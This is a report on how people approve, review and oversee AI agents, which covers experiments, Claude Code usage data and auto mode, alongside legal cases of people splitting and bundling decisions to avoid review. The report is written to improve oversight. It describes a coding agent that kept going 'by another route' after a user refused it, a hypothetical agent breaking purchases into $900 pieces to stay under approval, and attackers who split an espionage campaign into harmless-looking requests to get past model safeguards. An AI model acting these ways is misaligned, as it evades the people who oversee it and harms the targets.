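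- Supervising the agent was the whole job for Yan's participants, who had instructions to treat it like a new assistant. For the testers, each request interrupted their coding.
- Yan's simulated day had 18 actions, and some coding sessions had more than 50 requests.

Session length probably explains the least. The testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they could hardly have been tired. Neither experiment varied the other three conditions separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

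Anthropic's result is probably the better guide for an agent that renews software contracts, because nearly all of the agent's 1,000 actions a quarter would be harmless and the employee who approves them has other work to do. Yan's participants are more like someone who watches a personal assistant closely on its first day. The testers' 13.6% is also close to the 10% catch rate that the earlier detection model assumed for action review.

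### What the approval screen shows

Action review may perform poorly partly because of what the reviewer gets to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) centers on an example in which a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that it had filled with raw invoice data several steps earlier. As in the database-and-email leak, the last request looks harmless on its own.

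Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and assigned each to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full history of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the full history, but highlighted the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It didn't state whether this broke the user's instructions.

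| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With only 20 people per screen, the true benefit could be large, small or absent. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved seven of 30 of these unsafe requests on each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a chain of copied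 files.

These results weaken the case for enlarging the unit of decision whenever small harms accumulate. The volunteers still approved one action at a time, just before it happened, but those with the two fuller screens could judge it against the whole task. A company could keep approval just before each action and show the reviewer more of the task, instead of asking for approval of the whole task before anyone knows how it will go. Tversky and Kahneman's students likewise chose well once someone had done the adding up for them.

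Reviewers take longer when they see the combined effect, and they refuse more harmless actions. At the median speeds, reviewing the contract agent's 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours a quarter with the combined effect, compared with about four and a half with the short description. If two of the 1,000 actions are harmful and the rates in the experiment stay the same, the employee would stop about 0.6 more harmful actions with the combined effect (1.5 instead of 0.9) but refuse about 58 more harmless ones (141 instead of 83).

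In practice, the employee would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to study each screen. An employee who had approved 400 harmless requests in a row might stop reading the combined effect too. Showing the fuller screen only for actions that are hard to undo would save time and might help keep people attentive to it.

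### Changing the plan or watching it run

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people help more before an agent starts or while it works. Its 248 online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including credit card payments and flight bookings. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step as it came up, some could do both, and some could do neither.

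| Task | Where the agent tended to fail | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | In the plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarm | Rarely | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | While carrying out the plan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The percentages show how often the task ended correctly. Involving people made no significant difference on average, but it helped on particular tasks when they could act at the point where the agent failed. In the currency task, the plan put two trades into one step, so the agent always missed one unless the participant had split the step beforehand. Correcting steps later didn't help. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which only people who checked the steps could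 fix.

Even when He and colleagues gave the final plan their highest rating, the agent completed only 66.7% of tasks correctly. A manager who approves a sound plan for renewing a contract therefore can't assume that the agent will carry it out properly.

People were also poor judges of plans. The agent's plan for booking a television repair was flawed, but at least 90% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it to give the right result. Those who could edit plans were no better at telling good ones from bad. Their edits made plans slightly worse on average, mainly by changing correct ones. After such edits, success on the alarm task fell from about 92% to 79%. Editing also made the work more frustrating and mentally demanding.

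This suggests that moving approval from actions to plans may not solve the problem of inattentive reviewers, because a plan gives people more to think about but can mislead them if it looks plausible. The participants weren't experts, however, and a manager who has negotiated with the same vendor for years may notice a missing step that they would overlook. The agent also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date. Better models will probably write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot.

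### Stopping partway through a task

Checkpoints can come partway through a task as well as at its start or end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed them at intervals to reduce the total time a user spends checking, finding errors and having the agent redo its work. Each of 48 participants tried both this approach and a single check at the end. The intermediate checks were preferred by 39 participants (81%) and reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.54%.

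A simple example shows how this can save time. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each with a 2% chance of error, and a check takes as long as two steps. A check always finds an error, and the agent then repeats everything since the last one. A block of *n* steps gets through without error with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the agent needs *n*/0.98ⁿ steps on average to complete it correctly. Including the checks, the expected total is:

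- about 59 steps' worth of time with one check at the end
- about 44 with a check after every ten steps
- about 92 with a check after every step

In interviews before their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that seven of eight participants disliked checking only at the end, because by then the result could be far from what they had wanted. But one participant said that anyone who had to check every step would rather do the job themselves.

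The interval that saves the most time may not be the safest. The calculation assumes that people notice every error, which the other experiments contradict, and that the agent can redo any step. Irreversible steps, such as counter-offers, would still need their own checkpoints beforehand.

### From a session to a campaign

None of these experiments with agents tested a campaign or a deployment. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers in about 20, and most of He and colleagues' participants were expected to need about half an hour. That leaves little time for an approval to become outdated. Saying no is also easier in a simulation because no vendor is waiting for a signature.

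The results still apply to parts of a campaign. A finance director who approves a quarter's contracts has to read a plan, and may trust a plausible one too readily, as He and colleagues' participants did. Seeing the combined cost of all 40 contracts gives the director the kind of help that Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers. But the decline that Anthropic reported over 50 requests can't safely be extended to a whole quarter. An employee who answers 15 requests a day may recover overnight, or may grow more careless each week because nothing has gone wrong.

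Researchers could test for some campaign errors by simulating a quarter's purchasing decisions in an afternoon. They could give purchasing managers 40 simulated contracts and include one very bad deal to test for averaging, a small extra charge in every contract to test for accumulation, and a price that changes after approval to test for staleness. If some managers approved each contract and others approved the whole list, the researchers could see which errors each group missed. They would learn less about pressure from colleagues or the effects of months of routine.

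Deployments are harder to study because each one involves only one approval. Researchers would need about 200 deployments per approval method to reliably distinguish a method that leads to serious failures in 10% of deployments from one that leads to them in 20%. Few companies launch that many agents, and those that do may use the same model in all of them, so one fault could affect every result.

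A trial in a working organisation is more realistic for campaigns. The Indiana vaccine trial tested a larger unit of decision on real patients, and its results were easy to count. A company with enough purchasing teams could randomly assign some to approve each contract separately and others to approve the quarter's list as a whole. Bad contracts are harder to count than vaccinations, so the company would need an auditor to examine the signed contracts without knowing how each team had approved them.

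## Usage records and surveys of people who supervise agents

Usage records from real projects cover many more people than the experiments, over much longer periods. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Nobody knows how many of those requests or plans should have been rejected, so these rates don't measure how often users were right.

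### Why people might reject more plans

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, and notes that they push back on plans more often. People plausibly judge plans more carefully. A programmer who asked for a faster web page can see that a plan to replace the whole database goes too far, even though each command used to carry it out might look routine.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run.

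The gap between 97% and 39% has other explanations. Most single commands are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Anthropic's product documentation page *permission modes*, a user who wants changes to a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and describe them. A user who wants a different page layout may therefore count as rejecting the plan, just like one who has noticed a security hole. Users can also ask for a plan before any work starts, and those who do have probably set aside time to read it.

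The size of a plan could explain the whole gap. Suppose a reviewer objects to 3% of actions, whether they appear alone or in a plan, and rejects any plan that contains an action they object to. If each plan covers 16 actions and the objections are independent, the reviewer would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans without thinking any harder about them. Real plans vary in length and objections tend to cluster, so the exact match is a coincidence, but a larger unit gives people more to object to.

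People who make the planning decisions may also be following the agent's suggestions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026, asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These choices weren't mistakes, but most of them were determined by which option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

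### Users who enlarge the unit themselves

Many Claude Code users have stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off.

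Many of these rules give the agent far more authority than they appear to. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python, so the agent could run any code it wrote in that language. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had given up almost all control over commands. Otherwise, about half had. A user might write a Python rule to avoid approving the same test 30 times a day, but the rule would also allow a script that deletes the project.

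The approval screen can also enlarge the unit of decision. When Claude Code asks to run a command, it may offer the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who chooses this answer approves the command and also lets software, instead of the user, check actions for the rest of the session.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files (a few reports involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorizes whatever code that file contains. Because all 290 reports describe damage, they can't establish how often automatic approval leads to it. But the 31 uninformative requests suggest that asking the user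 about every action wouldn't have prevented all of the damage.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

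Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings at the time required new users to approve actions. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, so a person who looked away briefly could miss all of it.

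Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that stopped to ask only before irreversible actions would do so about eight times in 1,000 actions, compared with about 217 times under the more cautious rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested. However, almost half of the tool calls were for software work, which is often easier to undo than the contract agent's messages to vendors.

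An independent dataset suggests that people exercise most of their control after the agent has finished a piece of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work.

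The final code could still be unsafe despite these objections. For example, a user might reject three versions of a page because the menu looks wrong, then accept a fourth that exposes customers' passwords. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work. But according to an automatic scanner, code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work. Differences between the projects may explain part of this gap.

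The two sets of logs differ on how often the agent asks for guidance. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, and the agent asked in only about 3% of turns. Their volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, and most of their sessions took place later than Anthropic's, so either the users or the product could explain the difference.

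### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

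Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't show which mode causes less harm overall, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 sessions with serious harm. If it flagged 3,000 auto-mode sessions, 2.4% would be 72, so auto mode would have more sessions with serious harm despite its lower percentage.

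Users also chose the mode themselves. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had warned that auto mode wasn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have used manual approval where mistakes could do the most damage, and that would make manual approval look worse.

A session with manual approval can also include actions that nobody reviewed. A standing rule that allows Python still applies in manual mode, whereas auto mode suspends such broad rules and checks the script. Part of the gap may therefore come from standing rules rather than careless approvals. To separate the effect of the mode from differences in users and tasks, Anthropic would have to randomly assign willing users to each mode and count harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

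### Automated checks become the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, partly because it had stopped many more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers had. In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. By late November, interactive command-line sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except at organizations using a special configuration for US health privacy law, where they still started with manual approval. People who had already chosen another default could keep it.

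The software still reviews small units, and it needs a rule for what counts as one action. According to Anthropic, it treats a chain of linked commands as a single action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the software examines both the program and the command that starts it, so the agent can't hide a deletion inside a harmless-looking file. After the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to return to a person.

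In tests published in March, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

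When software checks individual actions, people mostly review plans, exceptions and finished work. A user who approves a plan can start auto mode with the same click, so one decision may cover hours of activity. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for review in the morning. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

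Some of the same customers return to a smaller unit when a mistake would be serious or affect someone else. The Nuro engineer checks each comment before the agent sends it to a colleague. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, verifies every step when the agent works on live infrastructure. These exceptions are sensible, though the customers' satisfaction is weak evidence because Anthropic chose them to promote auto mode.

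Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers and staff rely on. Under the new default, users have to remember to switch modes before such work. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which gives users fewer pauses in which they might notice that a task is becoming risky.

### What practitioners say they do

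Software practitioners describe more varied habits than approval rates show. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about several coding agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

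Respondents could select several ways of supervising an agent, and many combined them:

| What the person does | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupts or redirects the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Checks the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Sets limits before the agent starts | 50.5% |
| Lets the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviews changes step by step | 30.8% |

People also change the unit of decision to suit the work. Most respondents (70.1%) supervised important or risky tasks more closely, and 76.6% looked harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. Deadlines reduced scrutiny. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a program reported reading none of the code and shipping it once it passed a test. A log would show the same approvals whether the user trusted the agent or was in a hurry, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers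 not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

The interviews also show that the unit of a refusal can be unclear. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may want to block access to that file only, or may not want the agent to get the password at all. If the software records only the first meaning, the agent can comply with the refusal and still get the password another way, even if the user meant to prevent that.

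### Where the survey and the logs disagree

If nearly all requests are harmless, the 97% approval rate is compatible with 47.7% of survey respondents saying they read requests carefully. The survey also covered several products, and its volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and social media, may care more about permissions than most users do.

In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But unless something else restricts the agent, a standing rule that allows Python lets it run a script that reads any file the user can open, including saved passwords. Many users could sincerely refuse this access if asked directly, yet have already granted it through a rule they wrote to avoid interruptions.

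People can also be wrong about what influenced them. The analysts in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Surveys may therefore show what people approved more reliably than how independently they judged it.

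Salerno and colleagues relied on what people told them and didn't examine those people's logs, while Anthropic's logs don't include users' reasons. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking volunteers to share their logs and interviewing them about particular decisions. They could ask someone who had approved 50 commands in an hour what the 40th one did, and someone who had rejected a plan whether it was unsafe or just not what they wanted.

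## Documented cases of splitting and bundling decisions

People divided and combined decisions to avoid review long before AI agents existed. Executives picked among overlapping trading plans, armed forces can stretch the concept of an attack, and vendors may divide an AI system to qualify for exemptions under the AI Act. Cases involving cash deposits, forestry projects, insurance claims and foreclosure papers are documented in more detail, because courts or reporters have examined what people did and how the rules allowed it.

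### Cash just below $10,000

US banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government. Congress created this requirement in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. The report gives investigators a record to examine later, but it doesn't stop the transaction.

The federal regulation in the eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one for reporting if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000, paid in or taken out, in one business day. Branches don't count separately, according to the examiners' manual in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon therefore triggers a report if the bank knows that both deposits are by or for the same person. The rule doesn't combine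 transactions from different business days, so a customer who splits $18,000 into deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday doesn't trigger a report.

Businesses that receive cash have to look back much further than banks do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), they add up payments for one transaction, or for related transactions, over 12 months. If a customer buys a car with three monthly cash payments of $4,000, the third payment triggers a report. The dealer knows the payments are for the same car, whereas a bank may not know what a deposit is for.

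Because people can get around any fixed period, in 1986 Congress also made it a crime to "structure" a transaction, which means breaking it up to evade the report, even if the cash itself is legal. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

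### Waldemar Ratzlaf's gambling debt

*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. When he returned with cash to pay the debt, the casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. Banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt. A jury convicted him of structuring the transactions to avoid the banks' reporting requirement.

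The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished people who "willfully" broke it, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring, or splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, was illegal. Justice Ginsburg wrote that splitting cash isn't always sinister. A shop owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun wrote for the dissenters that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to get around a report already knows that the government regulates such transactions.

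According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, the ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases because investigators had seldom collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Within nine months, Congress removed the requirement that this crime be committed "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove only that someone split a transaction to evade the report, so Ginsburg's shop owner would be guilty.

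The reporting threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1970 while US prices have risen about eightfold, so it now catches much more ordinary business. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed for a higher threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports on harmless transactions, but it would also let people who split their deposits move more cash each day without being reported.

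### Forests of 70 hectares

In the EU, authorities must assess a project's environmental effects before approving it if those effects are likely to be significant. Member states may set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland set them at 70 hectares for new forests, 100 for reclaimed land and 50 for peat extraction.

Ireland's forestry rule already included some protection against splitting. It counted any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years toward an application's total area, so a developer couldn't avoid an assessment by planting 60 hectares one year and the adjacent 60 the next. But several developers could each plant up to 70 hectares side by side without an assessment.

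In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law. Ireland's thresholds for requiring an environmental assessment of three kinds of project took account only of size, and it hadn't ensured that people couldn't get around the law by splitting projects. In the Burren, a limestone landscape full of archaeological remains, a survey had found 59 new reclamation sites that averaged just over four hectares each and covered 256 hectares in total. None had been assessed. At Clonfinane Bog, a company began extracting peat in 1994 on an area below the threshold. By the time anyone asked about an assessment, in 1996, the works covered more than 50 hectares.

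Ireland argued that the Commission hadn't proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court replied that it didn't need such proof, because the defect lay in the wording of the Irish rules and the directive was meant to prevent damage. Ireland also pointed out, reasonably, that the reclaimed sites made up less than 1% of the Burren, but a small share of a landscape can contain much of its value.

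The European Commission lost its claim about sheep farming because it hadn't shown that grazing counted as a "project", although overgrazing had degraded large areas of western Ireland. Even a rule that counts small projects together therefore depends on an earlier decision about what a project is. The EU replaced the directive in 2011, but authorities must still carry out assessments before giving consent, according to a fact sheet from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

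### Intent to evade and common purpose

Lawyers can use two tests to decide whether divided activities should count as one. A test of intent to evade requires them to show that someone divided a transaction to avoid a rule. A test of common purpose requires only that the parts belong together, like three payments for one car. The Irish ruling goes further than common purpose. The court added up land-clearing projects in the Burren because of their combined effect on one landscape, even though the people who cleared the land may never have spoken to each other.

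The intent test spares people who stay below a limit by chance, such as a shop owner who takes in $9,500 a day. But intent is hard to prove, and prosecutors usually learn about it only after the transaction. Officials can apply the common purpose test beforehand without knowing anyone's motives, although they have to decide which parts belong together.

Adding up separate people's activities can also be unfair to people who come later. If ten neighbours each want to plant ten hectares and officials count the plantations together, the first seven can plant 70 hectares without an assessment. The eighth has to pay for one, even though their trees do no more damage than the others'.

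### Twelve purchases of $900

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy software but requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $1,000. The agent could make twelve purchases of $900 and spend $10,800 without any review. If the company also limits total spending without approval to $5,000, the agent must ask for approval before the sixth purchase, which would raise the total from $4,500 to $5,400.

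This can happen even if nobody wants to evade approval. A vendor might sell the same product for $10,800 a year or $900 a month. The annual contract needs an approval that takes two days, so an agent instructed to finish quickly picks the monthly plan. The agent's operator might also tell it to keep orders small because small orders go through faster. An agent trained to complete tasks quickly could pick up the same habit without being told to.

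The intent test is therefore a poor way to decide which of an agent's purchases need review. A manager might find a mention of staying below $1,000 in the agent's records, but often won't, and the company shouldn't have to settle whether software can intend to evade a rule. Under a common purpose test, the manager only needs to know that all twelve payments are for one product. The operator's intent still matters when the company decides whether to discipline them.

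### An espionage campaign in small parts

Splitting a task can also defeat an AI model's safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation against about 30 organisations, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers gave Anthropic's model the work in parts that looked harmless. People made decisions at only about four to six points in each campaign, and the AI did most of the work in between.

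Like an employee who approves one email at a time, the model handled the campaign in parts, and the harm was much easier to see in the whole. Human decisions didn't protect the targets either, because the attackers were the ones deciding. Anthropic could examine activity across many requests, and it banned the accounts after investigating. A company that provides a model can therefore sometimes catch splitting that the model misses, but only if a person or system reviews the larger unit.

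### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

One case of bundling comes from US health insurance. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, were signing off on such denials in batches.

Cigna's system, called PxDx, checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which the company would pay for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, including 121,000 by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

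Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a bill for $350 after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

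Few patients were likely to go that far. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

Batch approval also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that the company would then deny about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so Cigna would probably have lost money by denying these claims without batches.

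Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. On this view, the important human decision came when the company put a test on the list, much as a doctor's standing order covers a whole group of patients. Making one decision per test may be sensible for simple questions, such as whether a clinic has billed twice for the same test, but it is much less suitable for medical necessity, which can depend on facts in the patient's file. The denial letters carried a doctor's signature, which suggested that the doctor had considered the individual case.

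Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. The reviews couldn't block a test already done, but a patient who has just paid $350 for one may decline the next.

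### The lawsuits and new laws

Patients sued Cigna in California over health insurance denials that they describe in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) as made "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

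Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law. It also called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" in a court filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One of the remaining plaintiffs withdrew in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). That month's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a November 2027 trial date and a parallel class action in Connecticut. The court hasn't yet decided whether the batch denials were lawful.

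Since January 2025, California has prohibited insurers from letting an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own clinical history. Arizona's law addresses the unit of decision more directly. Since July 2026, it has required a medical director to review each such denial individually. The North Dakota Legislature (2025) received ProPublica's article as testimony.

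### Robo-signing

US mortgage companies had a similar scandal in 2010. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute in a full-time job. Many were affidavits, sworn statements that courts rely on as evidence. In them he swore that he had personal knowledge of the loan, but he hadn't checked the records. Newspapers called the practice robo-signing, and several large lenders suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their paperwork.

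In 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. The settlement required people who signed affidavits to review the records themselves, and barred the companies from paying staff in ways that encouraged haste.

Lenders argued that most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. Muney's defence of PxDx is similar, and both arguments may be right about most cases. But individual review is supposed to find the exceptions, such as a borrower who has paid or a patient whose test was necessary. The GMAC employee had about 50 times as long for each document as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim, and he still couldn't have found an exception without looking at the records.

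### Remedies for splitting

A cumulative counter adds up small actions since the last human decision. EU payment rules use such a counter for online payments of up to €30, which a bank may let through without its usual two-part identity check. The bank must require the check again after these payments exceed either €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which limit it chooses to use. Customers therefore have to complete an extra step occasionally.

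Counters are good at stopping one person or agent from splitting a purchase over a short period, but people can avoid them by waiting for a reset. If the $5,000 counter in the software example resets every month, a subscription of $900 a month never reaches the limit. If it resets every year, the sixth payment triggers a review. Giving each agent its own counter has the same weakness as Ireland's separate counts for each developer, so a company's agents need a shared count.

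For a counter to work well, the screen should also show the manager the running total for the year beside each new request. Suppose the counter returns to zero after the manager approves the sixth purchase. The next five purchases then go through, and the agent has to ask again before the twelfth. A manager who sees only these two requests, each for $900, may approve both.

Grouping by purpose catches splitting across agents, accounts and months. The company would treat every payment for one product or project as a single purchase, whoever makes it. This takes more work because someone has to decide what each payment is for, and staff will disagree about borderline cases. Grouping fails if the people or agents who want to avoid review also choose the labels. An agent could assign its twelve payments to twelve projects, which would make them look like separate purchases. But if a label is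 as broad as "office software", a manager could approve 40 contracts together and miss a bad one.

### Remedies for bundling

A minimum review time would prevent a doctor from denying 50 claims in ten seconds, but it would be expensive. At five minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours over the two months, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors. An insurer facing that cost would probably go back to paying many of the smaller claims.

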